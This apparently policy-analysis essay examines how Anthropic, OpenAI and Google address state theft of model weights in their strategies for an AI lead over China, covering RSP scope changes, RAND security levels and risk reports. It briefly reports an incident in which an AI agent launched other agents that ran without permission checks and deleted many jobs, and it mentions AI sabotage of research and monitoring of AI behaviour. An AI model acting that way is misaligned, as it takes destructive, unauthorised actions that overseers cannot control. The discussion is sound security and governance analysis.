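In a policy paper, a company asks governments to act, so it might reasonably leave out problems it has to solve itself. Governments control exports and decide whether distillation is a crime. Anthropic guards its own servers, and it discusses attacks by states in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

There is some evidence that Anthropic chose which dangers to describe to fit the remedies it wanted. When Chhabra called chips the most significant "controllable" factor, he was speaking to senators about things they could change. *2028* also makes a matching policy request for every reason it gives for the narrow gap between Chinese and American models in its unfavourable scenario.

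But distillation takes place on the developers' own services, and Anthropic still asks the government to help laboratories detect and prevent it. The case for government help against the theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service is at least as strong. RAND expected companies to need such help to reach the highest level of protection, and Amodei had told ChinaTalk that they would need it to stop states. By his own account to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's proposals to the White House included a request for help against espionage, so a similar request in *2028* would not have been new.

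This reading also explains only Anthropic's requests, not its forecast that China will have to wait until 2029 or 2030. That forecast depends on every way China might get the model, no matter who is responsible for preventing it.

Politics may have played a part. By May 2026 the White House had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it, so Anthropic was joining a campaign that was already going well. It could also cite criminal charges and press reports about smuggled chips, whereas successful espionage tends to stay secret. Anthropic may also have worried that talk of theft would weaken the case for export controls, since a sceptic could ask what the controls were for if China could steal the finished models. It could reasonably have replied that a shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, so the risk of theft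 is another reason to restrict chip exports.

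## OpenAI's coalition plan and Google's statements on democratic leadership

In July 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic published *2028*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a similar strategy in a *Washington Post* article titled *Who will control the future of AI?* His proposal began with the risk that model weights could be stolen. OpenAI has since sent Washington a series of papers about staying ahead of China, which gradually focus less on theft and more on electricity, distillation and computing power. Google has also said that democracies should lead in AI, but in far less detail.

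### Altman's four measures

Altman described a choice between two futures. The United States and its allies could develop AI and share its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments could use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option", he wrote, as quoted by Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, an account of the article for *Fortune*. He thought that the United States was ahead but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. He therefore wanted a global coalition under American leadership. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) gives his four measures in order:

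1. American companies should develop better cyberdefences and data centre security, in partnership with the government.
2. Companies and policymakers should build far more data centres and power plants.
3. The United States should set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips, training data and code other countries may keep in their data centres.
4. Countries should find a way to govern AI globally, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

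The first measure was meant to "prevent hackers from stealing key intellectual property such as model weights". According to Ma, Altman expected security to help the coalition keep its lead. He therefore linked theft to the strategy's success, which Anthropic's *2028* did not do. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* reports that his third measure included keeping sensitive chips, data and code in the United States. This could also make theft harder by giving thieves fewer places to target.

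Altman called the thieves "hackers", although he was writing about a contest with governments. Most readers would probably connect the hackers with those governments, but whether the thieves work for a state affects how much protection the coalition needs. The difference in protection could be as large as that between SL2 and SL5 on RAND's scale.

The security passage, as Axios quotes it, does not describe OpenAI's own security. Altman wrote that American firms "need to craft" better defences. This implies that the existing ones fell short, but the quoted passage does not specify by how much or against whom. Earlier that month, the press had revealed a breach that OpenAI had disclosed to its employees but not to the public. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* describes the hacker as a private individual and reports that employees worried that China could get in too.

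OpenAI was already seeking expert help. A few weeks before the article, it had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, would join its board's safety and security committee. Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI. Some customers may dislike a company's association with people who have intelligence experience, even when the company needs their help.

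The Decoder thought Altman's proposals favoured American technology companies, especially OpenAI, and objected to his wish to share costs with the government. OpenAI would certainly benefit from subsidised data centres. But RAND, which had no models to sell, also expected companies to need government help, so the request for a security partnership has a better justification than self-interest.

### The blueprint of January 2025

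Six months later, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, OpenAI published an economic blueprint, *AI in America* (2025). It lists chips, data, energy and talent as the "keys to winning", but not security. The foreword compares AI to the early car industry, and in this comparison a country loses its lead through regulation. Britain held its industry back with a law requiring someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag, while American officials removed obstacles.

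The blueprint includes a strategy for "frontier model security", but most of it concerns what people might do with a model. OpenAI wanted the government and industry to work out how to protect against misuse by criminals, terrorists and states, and against industrial espionage. It also wanted limits on exporting models to hostile countries that might "co-opt the IP". OpenAI does not mention model weights in the blueprint, or the possibility that a state might copy them from a company's systems.

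In its blueprint, OpenAI asked the government to brief companies on security threats and share its expertise on protecting intellectual property. Altman's article had instead proposed that companies develop the defences with the government as a partner. Relying on the government's expertise makes sense because intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work. OpenAI also proposed that companies working with the government to test their models be exempt from state laws covering the same risks.

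The company said that, for such a strategy, it had already published a safety framework, tested its models for national security risks, and formed partnerships with Los Alamos National Laboratory and the defence company Anduril. It also cited its openness about safeguards. But OpenAI did not specify in this list which thieves it could keep out.

### Weight security in other countries

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. In the submission, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", citing DeepSeek's R1, released that January, as evidence.

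Chris Lehane wrote that China had four advantages: it could direct money, energy and talent as it wished, press other countries to adopt its AI, benefit from burdensome American state laws, and benefit from restrictive copyright rules in democracies. He did not list espionage, although he also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party regarded violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw".

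Lehane discussed the theft of weights in his chapter on export controls. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but admit more countries to the first one. He wrote that American policy in first-tier countries should protect AI systems from "IP theft by the PRC and other malign actors", and gave the theft of model weights as his first example. This is more explicit than Altman's article because it names China as a thief.

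He suggested several conditions for data centres in first-tier countries:

- They should have no relationship with the military or intelligence services of China and its allies.
- They should not use Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips.
- Companies based in first-tier countries should control them.
- They should have up-to-date controls on cybersecurity, model weights and staff.

Countries in the second tier, which had failed to stop chips and other technology from reaching China, would face stricter conditions. But a Chinese intelligence service could also attack OpenAI's offices or data centres in the United States, and Lehane proposed no comparable requirements for American laboratories. He instead proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would give companies tools and classified intelligence about threats, including economic espionage by China.

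In return for taking part, companies would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to protect them from unauthorised access, including by the sophisticated, often state-backed groups known as advanced persistent threats. Lehane objected to the bill's liability rules and to a patchwork of state laws, but did not criticise its security requirements. Even so, he was asking for both secret intelligence to help OpenAI resist foreign spies and an exemption from the kind of law that would have required it to protect its models from them.

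OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to restrict model weights too tightly. Lehane wrote that any controls on them should balance protecting American intellectual property against the need for American models to outsell Chinese ones. He also wanted to make open-source models readily available in partner countries. States don't need to steal open-source models, so a lead based on both open and closed models depends on the closed ones.

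Lehane was much more definite about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He made no such forecast for the theft of a finished model, which would give China the results of that training directly. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, the regulation to which Lehane had attached his conditions on weight security.

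### Electricity and distillation

Altman wrote in 2024 that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI". OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, developed this second measure at length. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. In an October submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) put the American addition at 51 gigawatts and argued that electricity "underpins the US AI advantage".

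A leader with more electricity can run more chips, so a plan centred on power stations would help it recover from a theft, even if nobody designed the plan for that purpose.

OpenAI appears to have remained worried about spies despite the change of emphasis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing anonymous sources in the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, and that it had moved faster after DeepSeek released R1.

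OpenAI also complained of a different kind of theft by DeepSeek, claiming from early 2025 that R1 was partly a product of distillation from ChatGPT. Lehane did not mention this in his March submission, where he treated R1 mainly as a sign of how close the race had become. But on 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained about distillation to the House select committee on China. The Taipei Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quoted OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories.

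The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) summarises the evidence. According to OpenAI, DeepSeek disguised its employees' access by sending requests through other companies' services, and also used unauthorised resellers. "Stole" in the title refers to answers that DeepSeek obtained from ChatGPT, whereas in Altman's article the intellectual property that could be stolen was the weights and training data.

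The Foundation for Defense of Democracies thinks laboratories should keep improving their internal security. It wants Washington to help by strengthening the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the country's technical standards and which the foundation considers understaffed. The foundation's evidence is about distillation, but its advice would also help against theft of weights.

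### The papers of spring 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on preparing society for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, said it covered everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. The paper offers its ideas as a starting point for discussion and aims to expand opportunity, share prosperity and build resilient institutions. Its aims do not include a lead over China, so it has less need to discuss theft than Altman's article did.

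OpenAI's plan did warn of serious risks. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026), a critique for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes a passage that lists economic disruption, misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and loss of control over powerful systems. A stolen model could add to the misuse.

On 26 May 2026, twelve days after Anthropic published *2028*, OpenAI returned to the subject of competition between states in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. In it, Lehane (2026) called frontier AI systems "strategic assets" that could shape the balance of global power. He warned that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted" and wanted to help democratic countries keep a durable advantage. He wrote that compute was now the most critical resource for a nation that wanted to determine its own future.

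He proposed a reserve of "strategic compute", with chips, data centres, energy and technical staff ready for the government to run the best models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US oil stockpile for supply disruptions. He cited the example of Los Alamos, which could run OpenAI's o3 model because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

The comparison with oil explains the need for spare capacity, but theft works differently for models. An owner can see that stolen oil is gone but may never notice that a model has been stolen, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The reserve would also increase the number of sites that hold weights, although government sites may be better guarded than a company's own. Lehane asked for secure compute under government control but did not mention the theft of models.

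He did discuss hostile hackers. He said the newest models were much better at both threatening and defending critical infrastructure, so OpenAI was giving its most advanced cyber models to organisations with verified defensive duties to prepare them before adversaries and criminals could exploit the same advances. OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration" in its cybersecurity action plan. The approach assumes that defenders get the models first, but a state that stole an unreleased model could have it before they do.

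Four of OpenAI's texts answer the five questions as follows:

| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's article, July 2024, as quoted by Axios and Ma | Yes | Only as "hackers" | Not in the security passage | In part: government and companies should work together | By implication: security is meant to preserve the lead |
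| Blueprint by OpenAI, January 2025 | No, only industrial espionage | No | No | In part: it asks for government expertise | No |
| Submission by Lehane, March 2025 | Yes | Yes: China | No | In part: it asks for classified intelligence | No |
| Letter by Lehane, May 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI does not say in these texts how long a lead it wants, whereas Anthropic asks for 12 to 24 months. This makes it harder to judge how much a theft would matter to OpenAI's plan, because a company with a longer lead has more to lose.

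### Google

Google has not published a full lead strategy, so it has less to be candid about. Its best-known statement is in a blog post of 4 February 2025 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also wanted companies and governments that share these values to work together on AI that supports national security.

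Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. The framework recommends stronger protection against exfiltration as models become more dangerous, so Google addressed democratic leadership and stolen weights in separate documents. The sentence about democracies answers none of the five questions, but it also makes no forecast that a theft could invalidate. Hassabis and Manyika did not say how far ahead democracies should be or how democracies should use the lead time.

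In March 2025, Google sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan. Many resembled OpenAI's. Google wanted more energy for data centres, copyright rules that allow training on public material, and national legislation in place of differing state laws. On export controls, it was concerned that the diffusion rule would overburden American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Google had a direct interest because it has a large cloud business.

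Google has also accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee on China, which lists Anthropic and xAI among the other companies that have done so.

Hassabis told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind Western ones, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could advance beyond the frontier. If he is right, the research ideas behind an unreleased model might be more useful to them than a copy of a released one.

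## Anthropic's security standard and the attackers it excludes

Anthropic discusses the theft of model weights by states in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rather than in its main paper on competition with China. The RSP is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes such as an attack with biological weapons. Until 2026, it consisted mainly of promises to adopt stricter safeguards against both misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The safeguards were grouped into the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that Amodei described to ChinaTalk, and ASL-3 was the highest level that Anthropic defined in detail.

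A security standard is hard to judge without its scope clause, which lists the attackers the standard is and is not meant to stop. Anthropic changed the scope of ASL-3 twice between September 2023 and May 2025, excluding more attackers each time.

### States that choose their target

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 would offer some defence against state-level attackers. The promise was loose, since any measure that slowed a foreign intelligence service would arguably have satisfied it, but it did not exclude any state.

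In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the promise with a list of the attackers that were in and out of scope. It covered untargeted campaigns by state programmes, which might try the same known software flaw on thousands of companies, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. A government that wanted the newest Claude model in order to catch up in AI would go after Anthropic itself, so the list excludes the attacker that matters most to Anthropic's lead strategy. It also excludes most of the attacks that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

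The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the 2024 change as a clarification, and the change did make the standard clearer. It was unclear from the first version how much defence against states to expect, but the second made clear that Anthropic did not claim it could stop a state that had singled it out. Amodei gave ChinaTalk much the same account a few months after the change, leaving the task of stopping states to ASL-4 and ASL-5.

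However, Anthropic never wrote a detailed standard for the higher levels that Amodei expected to stop states. When it announced the policy's third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" until it knew more about the models they would apply to. It no longer uses ASLs to plan for future models and keeps the term only for safeguards already in place.

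The October 2024 revision also removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, because Anthropic said they were not yet capable enough to be potentially harmful. By May 2026, it was asking Congress to act against distillation. These positions are compatible, because the RSP is about whether a copied model could help cause a catastrophe, and the 2026 paper is about whether it could help a rival catch up. This difference also explains much of how Anthropic treats theft.

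### Insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In what Anthropic called "a minor revision", this version amended a footnote about insiders, people who already have access to a company's systems. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, the old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

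RAND's experts rated insiders as one of the likelier ways for a state to gain access. RAND includes insiders with good access among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so ASL-3 is narrower than SL3 in this respect, despite the similar names.

Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. One was that people with basic scientific training might use a model to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. This would become a major danger only if many people had access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's restrictions on almost any subject, than through theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees "who might be capable of model theft" did not much affect the risk. The other danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company's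 own research, which does not require theft.

The first argument is reasonable, since an intelligence service that had stolen a model would have little reason to give it to amateurs, although its copy might leak. But neither argument covers a rival state that wants to catch up. Such a state needs only one capable employee, and it would gain most by keeping its copy secret. The theft might then add little to the danger of biological weapons while removing most of the lead that Anthropic wants democracies to have.

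The timing looks suspicious, since Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. But a company has good reason to check every detail of a standard before claiming to meet it, and Anthropic published the change along with its reasons.

Attackers that the standard excludes would still face defences. Under the plans for ASL-3 security that Anthropic published in October 2024, more than one person would have to approve access to model weights. The company would plant fake weights to catch intruders, run a programme to detect insider threats, and sweep its offices for listening devices. It also wanted an in-house security team with expertise in advanced persistent threats. Several of these measures would hinder a foreign spy, but Anthropic does not promise that they would stop one.

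### Whether Anthropic met the standard

A post on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. The dispute was partly about partner organisations whose staff have physical access to the machines that hold Claude's weights.

Someone at Anthropic, replying in a personal capacity, said their impression was that the company was highly protected against every group in scope. They took these groups to include partners' employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. They said that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security. They added that Anthropic would still regard a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

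An outsider cannot settle whether Anthropic meets its standard, which calls for models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", because Anthropic cannot publish the evidence without helping attackers. The reply in the forum debate is also weaker than a formal statement from the company. An independent reviewer with confidential access could judge this better than either side of the debate.

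The dispute concerned attackers within the standard's scope, but it also matters to the lead strategy. If a partner's employee could copy the weights without a state's help, a state that recruited the employee could get them too, probably for much less than the billion dollars RAND assumes for a top-priority operation.

### Plans and recommendations in version 3

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company had promised from the start to pause if it lacked adequate measures before a model reached the next level. If a future level had required protection against states that Anthropic could not provide, the company would have had either to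 pause or to change the policy.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Since then, the RSP has listed two sets of measures for each dangerous capability: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

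In the announcement, Anthropic gave security against states as one of its reasons, citing RAND's 2024 judgement on SL5. Its two other reasons were that tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold and that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety. Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

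Anthropic told its safety readers that the highest level of protection was out of reach and would need government help, an unusually direct admission for a company policy. Less than three months later it published *2028*, which presents Washington with a strategy for beating China but doesn't ask for any such help. The earlier admission makes this omission harder to explain.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds, and three of them involve theft:

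| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Show that theft would not make individuals and small teams much more dangerous; guard against "opportunistic theft" |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; warn policymakers of the likeliest dangers | Show the same for well-resourced groups; security roughly at SL4 |
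| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects; keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | Show the same for groups backed by leading states, and for insiders with the highest access; security roughly at SL4 |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. In the second row, it promises less security than it recommends. It promises at least ASL-3, which it does not claim will stop a state that targets the company, but it recommends about SL4, which is meant to stop most routine state operations. In the third row, it promises projects and records but does not name any attacker it will be able to stop, and it says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

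The ASL-3 standard is not meant to protect against sophisticated insiders, but for the third threshold Anthropic recommends restrictions that would hold even against a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers.

### Why the recommendation stops at SL4

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" even at the third threshold, which it describes as a point where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A rival government that agreed with that description would have strong reason to make stealing the models a top priority, and only SL5 covers top-priority operations.

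The policy leaves some room for security above SL4, since it calls for developers to match their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If China stayed outside such a regime, this might require SL5. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because it saw little use in recommending a level that RAND had judged impossible. But the policy doesn't give this reason, and a reader who doesn't know the RAND scale could easily mistake SL4 for protection against everything a state can do.

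Anthropic also writes that governments and companies bound by the same safety regime need not regard one another as threats to their model weights. This makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, because a stolen model may do little harm if the government that took it is committed to strict safeguards and outsiders can check that it keeps them. But it doesn't make sense for a lead strategy, because a government that steals a model catches up just as quickly whether or not it follows safeguards.

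Models may reach the threshold late. Anthropic will consider it met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026, the company specified that steady overall progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. A model that could replace half of Anthropic's researchers would already be worth stealing, but the SL4 recommendation for automated research would not yet apply to it.

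### The argument against acting alone

Anthropic says it does not bind itself because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

The argument has some force when applied to theft. If the next-best American model were three months behind Anthropic's and poorly guarded, perfect security at Anthropic would delay a thief by only three months, because the thief could take the other model instead. A national lead depends on the security of every laboratory near the front, and Anthropic controls only one of them. This is a good reason to want common rules, but a less convincing reason for Anthropic not to set itself a security level and a date for reaching it, since a company can improve its security without stopping all other work.

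The RSP does contain a binding promise for when Anthropic is in the lead. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument, "along the lines of" its recommendations, that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. When it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level have strong precautions, it also promises to match them, delaying if necessary.

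The first of these promises is close to Amodei's idea of spending part of a lead on safety. It would also give Anthropic time to strengthen its security, but only if the lead still existed. If a theft erased the lead, Anthropic would remain bound by the promise until it detected the theft, and could then be released from it even though its own weak security had allowed the theft.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

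Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, though they are not firm commitments. Two of the goals concern security in general, and a series of research projects that Anthropic calls "moonshots" is longer-term.

Anthropic's broadest goal is to improve security "across the board" by 1 July 2027. It has a confidential list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them. It reasons that security depends on the weakest link, and RAND likewise warns that a single weakness is usually enough for an attacker. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for securing data centres physically and for securing the machines themselves, because it was building more data centres of its own. It does not say which RAND level the finished work would reach or which attackers it should stop.

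Anthropic also wants "eyes on everything" in its AI development by 1 January 2027. It would keep complete central records, and AI systems would search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. This would help against the insiders that ASL-3 excludes.

The moonshots are about the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of targets that the company has met or changed, records how they developed:

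| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic decided or reported |
|---|---|
| 19 February | It would launch projects by 1 April; one candidate was a small model of a research environment under extreme security |
| 2 April | It had started two projects: the secure environment, with a first study due on 15 May, and a way to check which model produced an answer, due on 30 September |
| 5 May | It moved the first study to 30 September to free people for the general security work |
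| 19 October | It had "broadly achieved" the substance of both goals, but had not worked on matching physical security controls |

The delay was probably sensible, since ordinary improvements help against every kind of attacker. But Anthropic also gave another reason. As of 5 May 2026, early discussions had left it sceptical that it could adopt network isolation, one of RAND's central SL5 measures, within one or two years. Powerful AI models, which would be the most worth stealing, might exist by then.

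Nine days later, it published *2028*, with its forecast that China would have nothing to match new American models until 2029 or 2030.

By October, Anthropic was somewhat more optimistic. It had built prototype environments to test how much strict isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". RAND had also thought it feasible to build well-protected centres for finished models. Training, which produces the newest weights, is harder to isolate because researchers constantly change the code and run experiments.

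The other moonshot has less to do with theft. Anthropic can now check that an answer came from a particular set of weights, and it presents this mainly as protection against intruders who secretly modify a model. The check would not detect a thief who copied the weights and left the original unchanged.

The security work may also come too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the deadline for the general security work is July 2027, so the models could reach the third threshold several months before Anthropic finishes even that. The Roadmap also cautions more generally that Anthropic "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

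### What the Risk Reports admit

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In February 2026, it promised that the reports would address gaps between its security and its recommendations. The first report includes a section on weight security among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, summarises the report's appendix on model weights. The ASL-3 security standard covers cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through new combinations of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

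That last statement is plainer about how good the protection is than any version of the RSP. It is also a claim about competitors, whose defences Anthropic presumably cannot inspect.

Anthropic expects the problem to grow, for three reasons. It uses computing power from more and more providers, and some have weaker security than others. Models' capabilities are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. The incentive to steal weights also rises as Anthropic closes easier routes to its models, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

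The third reason applies directly to *2028*, in which Anthropic asked Washington to help stop distillation. If the August analysis is right, stopping distillation would make stealing weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories, a risk that *2028* does not mention. The measures it recommends may still be worth taking, because distillation is cheap and common while stealing weights is difficult. But a government would need to account for this risk when dividing its efforts between preventing distillation and preventing theft.

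The appendix lists ten security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, two-person approval for access to weights, and a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version omits Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. The omission is understandable because a list of weak points would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the measures.

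External reviewers could fill the gap. The RSP requires an outside review only if a report has major redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one sooner. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time.

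Most of the reported incidents are about misuse and monitoring, but one is relevant to insiders. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion, according to ai.rud.is, but a spy copying files would try to leave no such trace. According to the same source, Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

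Anthropic also disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying that "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally". Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, one of the strongest Anthropic models available outside the company, scored 50.3 percent. A rival that stole Model 2 would therefore have a better research assistant than any Anthropic customer could use.

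### Admission or retreat

Critics see version 3 as a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He points out that the company promises a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as one. Anthropic could therefore still train and release a model that reached the third threshold, even with protection well below SL4, provided that it published its reasons and its promises about competitors did not apply.

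Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but argued that the old policy had been less binding than it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The history of the scope clause supports him on the facts. Anthropic revised it twice, and nothing in the policy prevented this. But breaking even a revisable promise has consequences for a company. Under the old policy, if a model had required security against states, Anthropic would have had to pause or else publicly rewrite its commitment, and either would have attracted attention. Under the new policy, it can describe the shortfall in the appendix of a long report and continue its work.

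The change has also made Anthropic more candid. In 2023 it promised some defence against states, without saying how much. By August 2026 it was telling the public that it could not stop the most capable states. Despite his criticism of version 3, Mowshowitz credits the company with volunteering many new facts in that report, including some he found "rather alarming". The blog ai.rud.is also approves of Anthropic openly stating that theft by states is out of scope.

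A company that would have to pause if it admitted a weakness has a motive to redefine its standard so that the weakness no longer counts, as Anthropic may have done with insiders in May 2025. Removing the pause requirement makes honesty easier, but it also removes much of the pressure to improve. The remaining pressure comes mainly from the Roadmap, and Anthropic sets the Roadmap's goals and grades its own progress on them.

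Four of these texts answer the five questions as follows:

| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of version 3, February 2026 | Yes | By implication, in citing RAND on SL5 | In part: ASL-3 is in place | Yes: SL5 will probably need government help | No |
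| RSP version 3.4, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part: it refers to ASL-3 | In part: Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations alone | No |
| August 2026 Risk Report, as described by ai.rud.is | Yes | Yes | Yes: it cannot stop the most capable states | Not in that account | Not in that account |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, October 2026 | Yes | No | In part: it should stop "most attackers" | No | No |

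Anthropic is far more open in these texts than in *2028*, but it still does not discuss how a theft would affect the lead. It comes closest in the Roadmap, where it wants industry-wide rules that avoid "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". The same page has goals for protecting model weights, but Anthropic does not mention that a stolen model would speed up the autocracies.

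## Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google has said that democracies should lead in AI, but it has not published a plan for staying ahead of China. It has written much more about stolen models in the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced in May 2024. Google tests its models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and the framework sets out the safeguards that each ability calls for.

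Google recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The recommendations are based on RAND's scale, so a reader can look up roughly which attackers Google has in mind. Google does not recommend SL5, the only level RAND designed to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations, for any of the thresholds.

### The levels in version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has five thresholds with a recommended level:

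| What the model can do or has done | Level in version 3.0 | Level in version 3.1 | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2 | 2+ | States might want the model, but society can defend itself and adapt |
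| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2 | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | 3 | A thief could advance to stronger models, but much of the acceleration comes from the systems around the model |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far stronger models |

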